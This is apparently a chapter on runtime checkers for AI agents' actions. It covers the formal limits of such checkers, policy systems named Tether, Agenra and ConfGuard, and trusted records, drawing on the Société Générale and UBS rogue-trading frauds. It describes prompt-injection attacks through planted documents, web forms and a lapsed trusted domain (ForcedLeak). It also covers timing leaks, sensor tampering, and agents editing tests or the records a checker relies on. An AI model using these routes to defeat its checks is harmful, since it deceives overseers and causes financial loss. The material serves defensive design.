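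In practice, the limits are tighter. A monitor can't simulate sending an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it, because there will be no reply until the email is sent. A payment to an outside bank has the same problem if the agent's next step depends on the bank's response. Inserting actions also changes the monitor's job. A monitor that pays any invoice still open on day 29 would meet the 30-day deadline, but it would be making payments itself, so under segregation of duties something else ought to check those payments.

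### Why a leak does not show in a single run

Suppose an agent knows whether its company is about to buy Northgate Paper. It pays Northgate's invoice at ten o'clock if the purchase is going ahead and at eleven if it isn't, so anyone at Northgate who knows this pattern can learn about the deal from the time of the payment. Either way, the payment goes to a listed supplier for the right amount. The checker's log shows one payment at ten o'clock, which looks normal. The checker can't tell from this log whether the time reveals anything, because that depends on when the agent would have paid if the deal had been off, and the log records only what the agent did.

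Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, gave requirements like this their name. An ordinary rule sorts individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A *hyperproperty* sorts whole systems, each represented by the set *T* of all the runs it could produce. Their leading example is *noninterference*, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what outsiders observe. Leaving out a condition on the type of system, it says:

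for every run *t* in *T* there is a run *t*′ in *T* such that *t*′ has no secret inputs and outsiders observe the same events in *t* and *t*′.

The checker has one run, *t*, but not the other, *t*′. Some ordinary business targets also depend on more than one run. For example, a limit on the average response time over all runs can't be judged from one run, because one slow run may be fine if the others are fast.

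With hyperproperties, refusing more actions can also cause a violation. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit, with nothing determining which. The possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that they must not depend on it. Restricting the system to the third option makes it always output the secret, which breaks the rule even though every run of the restricted system was also possible in the original. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) points out that shutting a system down to prevent a leak may not work either, because an attacker can learn something from the shutdown.

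According to *The Complexity of Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2021), a monitor that compares runs has to store the ones it has observed and check each new one against the growing collection. For some requirements, even that is not enough. *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces* (2025) discusses the requirement that every run must look to an outsider like some run that started from a public state. A run with no match so far may get one later, and a new run may have no match, so no finite set of observations can show whether the requirement holds.

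In practice, gates enforce a stricter rule that is a safety property and also rules out the leak, such as forbidding all messages after the agent has read a confidential file. Schneider notes that these substitutes imply the absence of a leak but are not equivalent to it. This difference causes false refusals, such as blocking an agent from sending out the lunch menu because it has read the acquisition plan.

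### Rice's theorem

The rules so far concern actions whose meaning is clear from the request. When the agent proposes to run a program, the checker would ideally determine in advance what the program will do. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can do this. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none (summarised by Sakharov on MathWorld).

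The usual argument starts from an earlier result of Alan Turing's, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will ever finish. Suppose somebody claims to have a checker that always answers correctly whether a program will send the payroll file to an outsider. For any program P, one can write this program Q:

```
PROGRAM Q
  1. Run P, with no access to files or the network, until it finishes
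  2. Send the payroll file to an outside address
```

Q sends the file if P finishes and never sends it if P runs forever. We could therefore use the supposed checker's verdict on Q to determine whether P finishes. Since no algorithm can determine that for every P, the checker can't exist.

Any checker for arbitrary programs must therefore refuse some harmless ones, approve some harmful ones or leave some undecided. For example, a cautious checker might refuse every program that contains an instruction to send the payroll file, including Q when P runs forever and Q is harmless. If the gate refuses undecided programs, as it should, the harmless ones among them become false refusals too. The theorem applies to any algorithm, including a language model, so using a more capable reviewer doesn't remove this limit. Real computers have finite memory, so a checker could in principle examine every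 state a program might reach, but for most programs this would take far too long.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs, and many individual programs are easy to judge. A company can therefore avoid this limit by restricting what the agent may propose. The payment request in the stationery example has four slots and no loops, so the checker can check it with a few comparisons. If the agent may submit only requests like this, and not `run(command)`, the theorem does not apply.

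A company that has to allow programs can instead monitor each one as it runs. Ligatti and colleagues report an earlier result that a monitor with access to a program's text can enforce strictly more rules than analysis before the program starts. The company could also require the agent to supply a proof that its program follows the rules, which the checker would then only have to verify.

### Datalog rules over a history

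Several systems published in 2026 give a checker a memory richer than a running total. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, record each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with links showing which earlier events may have influenced it. Their policies are in Datalog, a rule language from database research. A policy against sending out confidential data under an attacker's influence looks roughly like this:

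```
E is tainted    if E is untrusted input
E is tainted    if E depends on F, and F is tainted
E is sensitive  if E came from a confidential source
E is sensitive  if E depends on F, and F is sensitive

REFUSE A        if A sends data outside, A is tainted
                and A is sensitive
```

Suppose an agent reads a vendor's document containing planted instructions, then an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. The checker traces the email back to both sources and blocks it. The second and fourth rules refer to themselves, so they work for any number of steps between a source and the email. Datalog still always reaches a verdict, because it can derive only a finite number of facts. Rice's theorem did not apply to payment requests because their form was restricted, and here the same kind of restriction applies to the policy language.

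The links are deliberately conservative, so a model's output counts as depending on everything the model was given, whether or not it used it. How much ordinary work this prevents depends heavily on the policy. On AgentDojo, Palumbo and colleagues tested two policies on the same engine, both with an agent that receives frequent reminders of the user's request. Without the engine, 14.1% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks. A policy that refuses any consequential action once untrusted text is in the agent's context cut successful attacks to 0.6% but ordinary tasks to 33.2%. A policy that checks where each argument came from, and whether the user requested the effect, brought these figures to 0.9% and 62.5%. The second policy is clearly the better tradeoff, though the agent still completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than it did without the engine.

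Rules that refer to past actions can also enforce the order of a procedure. In a medical system with several agents, each agent had to get a supervisor's approval before querying a database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 trials, and with enforcement they made none. All 15 answers were correct either way. Palumbo and colleagues also used a gate to stop a coding agent from publishing code until security scans had covered every recent edit.

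### Tether and Agenra

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, attach the memory to files instead of events. Their system, mainly from Google DeepMind, is for agents that run arbitrary commands. Consider three commands in a row:

1. Upload `report.txt` to an outside site.
2. Copy the confidential file `servers.csv` over `report.txt`.
3. Upload `report.txt` to the same site.

The first and third commands are identical, so a checker without memory must treat them alike. Tether gives every file a label. The copy in step 2 changes the label of `report.txt` from public to sensitive, so the rule that only public files may leave blocks step 3. If the agent passes the data through several temporary files first, the label moves with the data.

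Tether avoids the problem posed by Rice's theorem by running each command before judging it. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds any network request at a proxy, and records the command's calls to the operating system. It then applies the policy to what the command did, and either makes the changes permanent or discards them. The recorded calls don't show exactly which data went where, so if a program reads one file and then writes another, Tether assumes that data passed between them.

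Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Tether stopped all 344 harmful runs within its scope and wrongly stopped 74 of 1,590 harmless ones, or 4.7%. Seventeen of the 74 involved reading secret files, as when a command searched every file on the machine and opened a secret one. On the same runs, Auto Mode in Anthropic's Claude Code, which uses a language model to review commands, caught 91.6% of the harmful runs and stopped 9.7% of the harmless ones. When the researchers gave it Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% of the harmful runs and stopped 3.5% of the harmless ones, fewer than Tether did.

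The first figure depends heavily on the qualifier "within its scope". That scope excludes runs that use databases or background processes, which Tether can block outright but can't yet follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that involve no forbidden flow of data, such as putting malicious code into a file the agent is allowed to edit. By the researchers' count, 28.2% of the runs on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other needed someone or something to judge the content. They also refined the policy on benchmark runs, so it may make more mistakes on new work.

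Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, focus on permissions that the agent uses up. In their main example, an agent may send the public part of a report to Alice once. The checker removes the permission before the email tool runs and doesn't restore it if the tool fails, because a failed call may still have sent the message. Alice's address comes from a lookup in a designated directory, and text from any other source can't change it.

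When each permission can be used only once, widening one can block a legitimate job and allow a forbidden one. Suppose an agent may delete file A once and file B once, and the checker uses the first permission on its list that fits. The permission for B is first on the list and the one for A is second. Someone then widens the first permission to cover either file. If the agent now deletes A, it uses up the first permission and can no longer delete B, but it can delete A again under the second permission. Each permission is still used at most once, but the checker doesn't add up the deletions of A across the two permissions, just as the two checkers didn't add up the payments from two accounts.

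A better way of choosing which permission to use wouldn't solve this completely. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and each works once. When the agent deletes A, the checker must use up one of them without knowing whether B or C comes next, and either choice can block a deletion that the other would have allowed. Shivakumar and colleagues therefore check changes to a policy before they take effect, by trying to prove that every sequence of calls the old permissions allowed is still allowed under the new ones. Of 51 changes they wrote as tests, the method certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that didn't.

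None of the three systems is an obvious choice for the £25,000 daily limit. Datalog as Palumbo and colleagues use it has no built-in notion of time, so the policy's author would have to do the bookkeeping by hand. Tether tracks labels, and its designers leave counts and rate limits to future work. Agenra's quotas count actions, so a policy could allow two payments of up to £10,000 each, but that policy would refuse five payments of £5,000, which the real rule permits. A short program that keeps a running total is better than any of them for this limit. Tether and the Datalog system are worth their extra complexity when the risk depends on where data came from, and Agenra is worth it when the risk depends on how often the agent does something.

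### A proven checker can enforce the wrong policy

The cores of Tether and Agenra come with proofs in Lean, a programming language whose small central program checks every step of a proof. Some of Tether's proofs are about the checker itself and show, for example, that adding a permissive rule can't cancel another rule's refusal, that the order of the rules makes no difference, and that a refused action changes no labels. Others are about the 24-rule policy that Sistla and colleagues used in their tests. One of these shows that if the agent's context contains no data labelled secret at the start, none ever enters it, however long the run. Testing couldn't establish this because no one can test every run.

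The proofs don't show that the policy is the one the company needed. If somebody types a limit of £250,000 instead of £25,000, the proof that the day's total never exceeds the written limit still holds. If nobody labels a confidential file, it gets the default label, so the theorem about secret data doesn't protect it. The theorem also doesn't protect against false records.

Whether a policy's terms match actions in the outside world must be checked separately. Schneider warned that a rule against sending after reading works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any "buried deep within the bowels of the target". Tether ran into this problem. Its proofs concern abstract actions such as "copy" and "upload", and a separate, unproved component determines which of these a command has performed. When the researchers tested an early version against a hostile agent, 40%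 of the agent's attacks succeeded. The component had failed to account for hard links, for example, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, no attacks succeeded, but the testing involved only ten tasks.

Agenra's report example shows how hard it is to write down even a simple intention. The first policy required anything sent to Alice to be public, so the agent could also send her unrelated public text. Shivakumar and colleagues added a rule that the text must come from the tool that removes confidential fields. An attacker's document passed through that tool still met the rule, so they needed another rule for the tool's input.

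Proving that a change preserves old work doesn't show that it is safe, either. Raising the number of permitted emails from one to two keeps every previous sequence working, but it also lets the agent send the report twice. The model used in the proof can also leave out behavior of the real system. The developers of Dyad, an application builder, raised its agent's free-message quota from five to ten, and Agenra certified the increase. But Dyad restores the quota when a message fails and resets it after a period, and the model includes neither behavior. The certificate therefore covers only successful messages sent one after another within a single period.

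A company can at least look for mistakes in a policy by searching for forbidden actions that it allows and for legitimate jobs that it blocks. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic alterations to a policy and ran both searches. Five of the altered policies allowed too much, two both allowed too much and blocked legitimate work, and 22 only blocked legitimate work, so a search for forbidden actions alone would have missed them.

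Both searches still need someone to specify what is forbidden and what is legitimate. Palumbo and colleagues use a language model to translate written instructions into Datalog, then check that every instruction has a matching rule and that every rule is based on an instruction. This check can catch a clause that the model dropped, but not one that the company never wrote down.

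## Where the checker gets its facts

A correct rule can still give a wrong answer if the checker applies it to a false record. Suppose the stationery budget has £1,350 left, and the agent may enter expected refunds in the budget file. Northgate Paper promises £4,000 back for a damaged delivery, so the agent enters the refund and the file shows £5,350. The agent then proposes a £4,500 payment, and the checker approves it, as Rule 3 requires, because the file shows enough money. If the refund never arrives, the company has overspent by £3,150.

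The agent in this example can write one of the numbers the policy depends on. It isn't dishonest and hasn't found a gap in the policy. Traders at Société Générale and UBS used the same kind of access to hide positions worth billions, and the inquiries that followed recorded which facts each check used.

### The €125 million limit at Société Générale

Jérôme Kerviel worked at the French bank Société Générale, on a desk that traded turbo warrants, a type of option. The desk was allowed to make only small, brief bets on whether the market would rise or fall. The bank limited the desk's net position, meaning what remains after purchases and sales offset each other, to €125 million.

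Société Générale's *Mission Green* (2008), the report by the bank's internal inspectors, traces Kerviel's unauthorised bets back to 2005. By the end of June 2007 he had bet €28 billion on a fall in share indices. He closed that position, built another of €30 billion by the end of October, and finished the year with a hidden profit of about €1.5 billion. Between 2 and 18 January 2008, he bet €49 billion on a rise. The bank discovered the position that weekend and spent three days selling it, at a loss of €6.4 billion, or €4.9 billion after subtracting the earlier profit.

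Kerviel's manager did compare the desk's net position with the limit, and the inspectors found no fault with how he did it. The position appeared to comply because Kerviel had also recorded fictitious trades in the opposite direction. If *R* is the real position and *F* the fictitious one, the manager was in effect checking whether

|*R* + *F*| ≤ €125 million.

When *R* is €49 billion and *F* is about −€49 billion, the left side is close to zero. The limit was reasonable and the arithmetic was right, but Kerviel himself had supplied the value of *F*.

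He also had to hide his profits, because a gain of €1.5 billion would have revealed how much he was betting. The inspectors counted three kinds of concealing entry:

- 947 fictitious trades offset his real positions and the gains or losses building up on them.
- 115 entries paired a purchase with a sale of the same quantity at a different price, which created a false profit or loss without changing the position. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded buying 2,266,500 SolarWorld shares at €63 and selling them at €53, a fictitious loss of €22.7 million.
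- At least nine entries were provisions, which are corrections to the calculated value of a portfolio. The largest reduced his apparent earnings by almost €1.5 billion.

The limit still worked on positions Kerviel had not hidden. In October 2007 the risk department told the desk it was €10 million over its limit, because Kerviel had kept positions in three companies' shares overnight. His hidden bet against the indices was then approaching €30 billion.

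### What the other checks used

A bank usually discovers a fictitious trade when it asks the other party for confirmation. Kerviel chose types of trade that his bank confirmed late or not at all, and he cancelled them before anyone checked. Some listed a placeholder such as "pending" instead of a real counterparty. The front-office system, which supplied the risk figures, counted these trades, but they never reached the back-office systems that settle trades.

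Several other checks could have exposed him, and they differed in who controlled the facts:

| Check | Record used | Who could change the record | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk's net position against its limit | Trades in the front-office system | Kerviel | The desk appeared to comply |
| Front-office trades against the accounts | Both sets of books | Kerviel, on the front-office side | Staff found gaps and accepted his explanations or corrections |
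| Deposits owed on futures | Daily statement from the clearing broker | The broker | Nobody analysed the figures for each account |
| Exchange's enquiry into his trading | The exchange's own information | The exchange | Compliance staff passed on Kerviel's answers |
| Capital the bank must hold | Copy of the trades sent on 8 January 2008 | Nobody on the desk after that date | The result led to his discovery |

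The inspectors' central finding was that the control departments had mostly carried out the checks their procedures required. These checks had found many signs of the fraud. The inspectors identified 74 alerts about Kerviel's trades, of which 39 had a direct link to the fraud, 25 an indirect link and ten no established link. In April 2007, for instance, staff traced most of a €95 million gap between the front office's figures and the accounts to three futures trades with a "pending" counterparty, all of which were fictitious.

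Staff generally asked Kerviel what had happened and accepted his answer, which he supported with forged emails on seven occasions. Their procedures required them to resolve the discrepancy, but not to verify his explanation or tell a superior. Because the check only compared two sets of books, Kerviel could make them agree by cancelling his own suspicious trade, which completed the staff's task.

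This finding clears the control departments more than the managers. The inspectors also wrote that Kerviel's direct manager never examined the desk's trades and earnings in detail, and that doing so would have exposed the fraud. Their account is the bank's own, and they could not question a trading assistant whom they suspected of helping Kerviel.

Some useful checks did not exist at all. Nobody reviewed cancelled trades, trades with distant start dates, placeholder counterparties, very large positions before offsetting, or provisions entered and removed within a month. The inspectors thought that such reviews would probably have exposed Kerviel. A check on the gross position, for example, would have used

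|*R*| + |*F*|,

which comes to about €98 billion in the January example. Each fictitious trade lowers the net figure but raises the gross one, so a trader can't satisfy a gross limit by adding entries. Reviewing cancellations works for a similar reason, because every trade that Kerviel removed left another cancellation behind.

A gross limit of €125 million might have stopped the desk's normal work. Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008) explains that legitimate trading of this kind can involve many large, offsetting trades that each earn very little. But a much looser gross limit could still have caught €98 billion.

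The bank also had figures that fictitious trades could not change. Its subsidiary FIMAT, which cleared the futures trades, required a deposit against each real position and sent a daily statement showing the amount for each account. One account contained only trades from Kerviel's main portfolio. From April 2007 its deposits averaged a quarter of the division's total with FIMAT's Frankfurt office, and in early November they reached 60%. The staff who received the statement only had to cover the total, and they did not know whose account it was.

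In November 2007 the futures exchange Eurex also wrote to the bank about Kerviel's trading. In one question, it mentioned purchases worth nearly €1.2 billion in two hours, almost ten times the desk's limit. A company can therefore receive trustworthy facts and gain nothing if no rule uses them.

### How a second calculation exposed the trades

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his profits with eight fictitious forward contracts (agreements to buy or sell something later at a fixed price), recorded as deals with one of the bank's subsidiaries. The daily report on counterparty risk (the risk that the other party will fail to pay) left them out because it treated deals within the group as riskless. In early January he had staff replace the subsidiary with an outside broker as the counterparty.

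On 7 January the daily report showed a huge exposure to that broker, and staff suspected a mistake. One of them asked Kerviel about it and later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the contracts on 9 January, the alert disappeared the next day, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

But on 8 January the back office had already sent a file of trades to the finance department, which calculates how much capital the bank must hold against its risks. Cancelling the contracts in the trading system did not change that file. On 15 January the calculation came out far higher than staff expected, and they traced this to the eight contracts.

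Kerviel then gave several explanations. When he learned that the broker's lack of a collateral agreement was causing the problem, he named a different counterparty, which greatly reduced the calculated risk. On 18 January he produced a forged confirmation from that counterparty. A manager suggested calling the counterparty directly the next day, and the bank discovered that the trade did not exist.

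The second calculation used the same false trades as the first, but it still helped because it measured counterparty risk. A fictitious contract that offsets a real bet makes the market risk look smaller, but it also implies that an outside party may owe the bank a great deal of money. Kerviel had chosen entries that produced an acceptable net position, but the
 same entries produced an unacceptable counterparty risk.

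That can't be the whole explanation, since the daily report also measured counterparty risk and had triggered an alarm a week earlier. The capital calculation also had a copy that Kerviel couldn't edit, and the finance staff kept asking for documents after he had cancelled the trades. Luck played a part too, because the contracts might not have stood out in either calculation if he had left them with the subsidiary.

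The documents were a weak check until somebody contacted the other party. On 16 January an accountant asked another department to verify the eight contracts. The department replied that it had received confirmations and that the entries were correct, but it was relying on forged papers from the trader, Kerviel, so its answer was not independent of him.

The bank's first corrective measures included stronger identity checks, such as biometrics. These may prevent other frauds, but the inspectors found no sign that Kerviel had used a colleague's login without permission. An identity check can confirm who made an entry but not whether the entry is true. The cryptographic approvals in Ma and Schmid's gate have the same limit, because they prove which request the checker approved but not that the supplier delivered the paper.

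### UBS and its 2008 review

In July 2008 the Swiss bank UBS reviewed its own controls because of unauthorised trading at Société Générale. According to the *Final Notice* (2012) from the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, the reviewers accepted that no bank could prevent all unauthorised trading but found no deficiency at UBS that a rogue trader could systematically exploit over a long period.

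The review did list three weaknesses: reports on cancelled and amended trades were not revealing abnormal patterns, supervisors lacked good information, and control staff did not challenge traders enough. It also suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded fund (ETF) business. A follow-up in December 2010 concluded that training and a new computer system for supervisors had largely dealt with the three weaknesses. It dropped the ETF review because internal auditors had recently covered that desk.

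By then, Kweku Adoboli, a trader on the ETF desk in London, had been concealing unauthorised trades for two years. An independent investigation later dated the first of these trades to December 2008, five months after the review. His losses had reached $2.3 billion when UBS discovered them in September 2011, and a court convicted him of fraud the following year.

When two parts of a bank trade with each other, the trade should appear in both sets of books. UBS's risk system let a trader name the other party as "internal" and did not require a matching entry. Adoboli could therefore create a trade that offset a real position without anyone else recording the other side. None of the four findings that the notice lists from the 2008 review concerns what a trader could enter in the risk system.

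Adoboli also recorded some real trades late. A gross limit does not solve this problem, because it counts only recorded trades. UBS could find the missing trades only by comparing the risk system with another record, such as the system that settled futures with outside parties. UBS did find discrepancies this way, and staff then asked Adoboli to explain them.

The balance-sheet check for July 2011 showed one discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs. Adoboli had to explain it formally on 24 August, and a committee concluded that no money was at risk. He removed the discrepancy a week later. During August he also asked the finance department to leave $1.6 billion of profits and losses out of the results temporarily, and junior staff did not properly question the request. *UBS trading losses in London* (2012), by the Swiss regulator FINMA, adds that the control departments never combined what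 each of them knew.

The new system for supervisors did not help much either. Its report on late, cancelled and amended futures trades did not work until 26 August 2011, and after that it went only to the traders on the desk. The equivalent report on ETF trades went to a supervisor who was no longer responsible for them. FINMA also found that an important control report had stopped appearing for several months without anyone noticing. A supervisor who expects to hear only about problems can easily assume that a missing report means there are none.

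Banks have not eliminated the problem since. The FCA, which succeeded the FSA, reported in *MBL fined £13m for serious control failures* (2024) that a fairly junior trader at Macquarie Bank's London branch recorded more than 400 fictitious trades between June 2020 and February 2022. He got around three important controls, and the bank already knew about some of the weaknesses. Unwinding the trades cost about $57.8 million.

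### Which facts an AI agent may supply

The checker can safely rely on the agent for some statements in a payment request. If the agent enters £4,800 as the amount and the checker approves, the executor sends £4,800, so the request accurately describes the payment. But if the agent adds that the company owes Northgate £4,800, it is making a claim about the outside world, and approving the request does not make that claim true. Kerviel's fictitious trades looked like descriptions of actions, but no outside party had agreed to them.

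For claims of this second kind, the checker needs a *trusted record*, a source of facts that the proposer cannot write to. An O'Reilly essay on prompt injection gives the example of an email that tells an agent to "wire them their balance". The agent may work out an amount from the email, but the checker should look up the real balance in the company's accounts.

The same essay's sample policy refuses invoices above $50,000 and sends those above $10,000 to a person. It would stop a payment of $1.2 million. But if the supplier is owed $900 and the email says $9,000, the limits alone would let the payment through.

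Test results need similar care. Suppose a coding agent proposes to release a new version of a program and reports that all the tests passed. The checker should get the result from the machine that ran the tests and confirm that it belongs to this exact version. Even an accurate result can mislead if the agent can edit the tests, because it can delete any that fail. The company therefore also has to keep the required tests somewhere the agent can't change them.

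An action's purpose is harder to verify because there is often no outside record of it. If a policy allows larger payments for emergency repairs and the agent fills in the reason, the agent can raise its own limit by claiming an emergency. The company could remove the exception or have a person declare the emergency. It could also set the purpose in advance, as Progent does by drafting its policy from the user's request.

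Some of these problems can be solved fairly simply by letting the agent's entries tighten a limit but not loosen it. In the stationery example, the checker would deduct each payment immediately and add the £4,000 refund only when it appears on the bank statement. At Société Générale, an equivalent rule would have counted an offsetting trade only after the other party had confirmed it.

Such a rule causes false refusals. Banks commonly wait until a few days before a trade's start date to confirm it, so a desk with genuine offsetting trades could appear to be over its limit for weeks. Staff would have to seek confirmations earlier or allow some room for unconfirmed trades. Traders' complaints about refusals would at least draw attention to the unconfirmed trades.

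An agent can also change a record without having permission to write to it. It might email the accounts department to say that Northgate has a new bank account, and a clerk might then update the approved list. The list shows the clerk's name, but the new account number came from the agent, much as the answer about Kerviel's contracts came from his own papers. Before trusting a record, a company has to find out what evidence people use when they change it.

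### ConfGuard's check against a physical model

Some facts can't be looked up and have to be estimated. A maintenance system, for example, has to use sensor readings to estimate how much longer a jet engine will last. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *ConfGuard*, describe a gate for AI agents that use such estimates to order maintenance. They consider attackers who plant instructions in a manual the agent reads, and attackers who slightly alter the sensor readings.

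The first check uses the fact that an engine's remaining life does not go up and normally falls by one cycle for each cycle of use. It runs before the agent sees the estimate:

1. The checker takes the last 30 estimates that it accepted for this engine and subtracts the cycles that have passed since each one. If the engine had 80 cycles left ten cycles ago, it should have about 70 now.
2. It takes the median of these results as the expected value, so one bad estimate has little effect. Estimates stop at 125 cycles, and the checker allows an engine near that ceiling to stay there.
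3. If the new estimate is too far above or below the expected value, the checker sends the case to a person. It also does so if the lower end of the estimate's error range is too far below zero. Otherwise it accepts the estimate and adds it to the history.

The method sets the tolerance using a sample of engines that nobody has attacked. The operator chooses an acceptable rate of unnecessary escalations, such as 5%, and the method keeps the expected rate at or below that level, as long as the engines in use resemble those in the sample.

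The second check runs after the agent has decided what to do. It takes a range of about 28 cycles either side of the estimate and works out how urgent the maintenance is:

```
upper end below 25 cycles    MAINTAIN NOW
lower end above 60 cycles    NO ACTION
anything else                INSPECT

Agent chose a different urgency: REFUSE
```

Suppose the estimate is 70 cycles, and a planted bulletin persuades the agent to order immediate replacement. The agent may still report the 70 cycles truthfully, so a check on that number alone would pass. ConfGuard refuses the order because the range around the estimate, 42.1 to 97.9 cycles, calls for an inspection. The agent then gets one more attempt before the case goes to a person.

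Arunkumar and colleagues tested the first check on 10,196 sets of readings from 100 simulated engines, comparing it with a simpler check that the estimate lies in a fixed, physically possible range. An attacker who knew the rules and had one attempt could have caused unnecessary urgent maintenance in 52.9% of healthy cases with the fixed range and 4.6% with ConfGuard. The attacker could have hidden an approaching failure in 15.1% of critical cases with the fixed range and none with ConfGuard. When there was no attack, ConfGuard escalated 2.7% of cases.

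A general detector of unusual sensor data did slightly better against a fixed attack, stopping it every time. But an attacker who knew the detector's threshold succeeded in 50.4% of healthy cases. Such a detector measures how unusual the readings are, which doesn't clearly limit how far an attacker can move the estimate. ConfGuard limits this directly. If the history implies 70 cycles, the honest estimate is 68 and the tolerance is *τ*, an attacker can raise the estimate by at most 2 + *τ* cycles without triggering the check.

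The researchers also tested both checks with an agent running on Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model:

| Protection | Planted text changed the urgency | Altered sensors caused a harmful order |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | 29% | 54% |
| Check on where each value came from | 29% | 54% |
| ConfGuard, first check only | 26% | 8% |
| ConfGuard, second check only | 0% | 88% |
| ConfGuard, both checks | 0% | 12% |

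The check on where values came from did not stop attacks that altered sensors, because the false estimate came from the proper source. The second check's attack success rates are zero because an attack counts as successful only if the urgency differs from what the rule gives, and the check refuses exactly those cases. These zeros show that the program worked as intended and that the agent no longer has any real say over urgency. The agent still chooses parts and schedules the work, and planted text corrupted those choices in 16% of cases with the other two checks in place. Adding the check on where values came from reduced that to zero.

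The most useful result is the 88%, which is worse than the result with no second check. When altered sensors made a healthy engine appear close to failure, the agent often ordered an inspection instead of immediate maintenance, which broke the rule but happened to be harmless. The checker refused the inspection and told the agent that the rule required immediate maintenance for that false reading, and the agent complied. A strict checker with bad data can therefore override caution that would have limited the damage.

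At Société Générale, a second calculation helped even though it used the same false trades. ConfGuard's second check made things worse because it drew the same kind of conclusion as the agent from the same false estimate. Repeating a calculation protects against mistakes in the calculation, but to catch a false input, the second calculation has to use another source or test a consequence of the input that turns out wrong when the input is false, as ConfGuard's first check does with the engine's history.

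The evidence is limited because two of the three sets of sensor data come from simulations, the planted texts came from templates, and all the models were small. On the third set, from a real air compressor on the Porto metro, ConfGuard reduced the share of cases in which an attacker could cause a false alarm from 99.8% to 10.4%, and the share in which an attacker could hide a failure from 50% to 18.3%. These figures are rough because the test data included only two failures.

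### When the trusted record is wrong or late

An attacker who controls the sensors can gradually change ConfGuard's history, so it is not a fully trusted record. Each small shift passes the check and enters the history, and the next expected value moves with it. Causing a false alarm on an engine at the 125-cycle ceiling takes at least four such shifts. Given enough time, an attacker could cause a false alarm in 63.8% of healthy cases.

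A record that changes rarely is harder to corrupt but more likely to be out of date. Arunkumar and colleagues tried updating the reference only when somebody inspects the engine. With an inspection every 25 cycles, the attacker's success rate fell to 48%. With one every 50 cycles, it was 65.5%, slightly higher than with the original history. The old reference no longer matched the engine, so the checker had to tolerate larger differences.

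A record can become false without anyone changing it. The O'Reilly essay describes an attack called ForcedLeak, which researchers at the security company Noma demonstrated in 2025 on Agentforce, Salesforce's system for AI agents. They put instructions in a web form, and the agent later sent customer data to an outside domain. The domain was on Salesforce's trusted list, but its registration had lapsed, and the researchers had bought it for about five dollars. The agent could not edit the list, and the entry had presumably been correct at first.

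A company can reduce the risk of outdated entries by giving each one a date and an expiry. Once an entry expires, the checker treats it as missing and refuses any action that depends on it until someone confirms the entry again. The right period depends on how quickly the fact changes. A supplier's bank details might stay valid for a year, while an account balance can be wrong after the next payment.

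Missing data needs the same treatment. On 2 and 4 January 2008, files failed to reach Société Générale's risk department, so its daily report did not include current trades. A gate that keeps using yesterday's figures after such a failure can approve payments from money the company has already spent. Refusing payments is safer, but then every data failure also stops legitimate work. A company could keep making small payments from a reserve set aside for such failures and hold the larger ones.

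An expiry date doesn't help if the record was wrong from the start. If a clerk mistypes Northgate's account number in the approved list, the checker will refuse payments to the correct account and may approve one to a stranger. The checker can compare the list with a second source, such as the name that the receiving bank holds for the account. A mismatch shows that at least one of the two records is wrong, but not which one, so a person has to find out. That person should call a number from the original contract rather than one from the latest invoice, which may come from a fraudster.

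The second source also has to get its facts independently of the first. If a clerk copies the account number from a fraudulent email into both the approved list and the invoice file, the two records will match, and the checker will approve the payment.

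## Independence between proposer and checker

If a clerk copies a fraudster's account number into two records, the checker can't use one record to confirm the other. Dual control, where one party prepares a payment and another approves it, can fail in the same way. The approval adds very little if whatever misleads the first party also misleads the second.

### How a shared cause weakens two checks

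Suppose a program checks every payment and a manager reviews the ones it approves. Working alone, each would miss 1% of bad payments. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss 1% of 1% of bad payments, or one in 10,000.

But the program and the manager may rely on the same supplier list, and then a false entry misleads both. Engineers call this a *common cause failure*. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that such failures can undo the benefit of redundancy, and they credit the nuclear industry with most of the early work on the problem. The simplest calculation uses the *beta-factor model*, which assumes, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, that a common cause makes every component fail at once. If *q* is the miss rate of each check and *β* is the share of its misses that come from the common cause, both checks miss a bad payment with probability

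*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)².

The first term covers the shared misses, and the second covers separate misses that happen to coincide. With *q* at 1% and *β* at 10%, the total is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 1 in 925. Sharing a tenth of their misses therefore makes the pair miss together almost eleven times as often as they would if all their misses were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Two checks both miss | Three checks all miss |
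|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 10% | 1 in 925 | 1 in 999 |
| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |

When the checks share 10% of their misses, a third check hardly helps, and adding more cannot bring the combined miss rate below 1 in 1,000. Reducing the shared portion to 1% helps far more than adding checks. The model is crude because a real cause might disable only two of three checks. *Handbook Vol. 1*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), lists it alongside more detailed models.

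The bottom row describes a company that runs the same deterministic checker twice on the same data, which adds nothing. A second team could write its own program from the same policy, which would catch some coding mistakes, but both programs would still approve anything the policy should forbid but doesn't.

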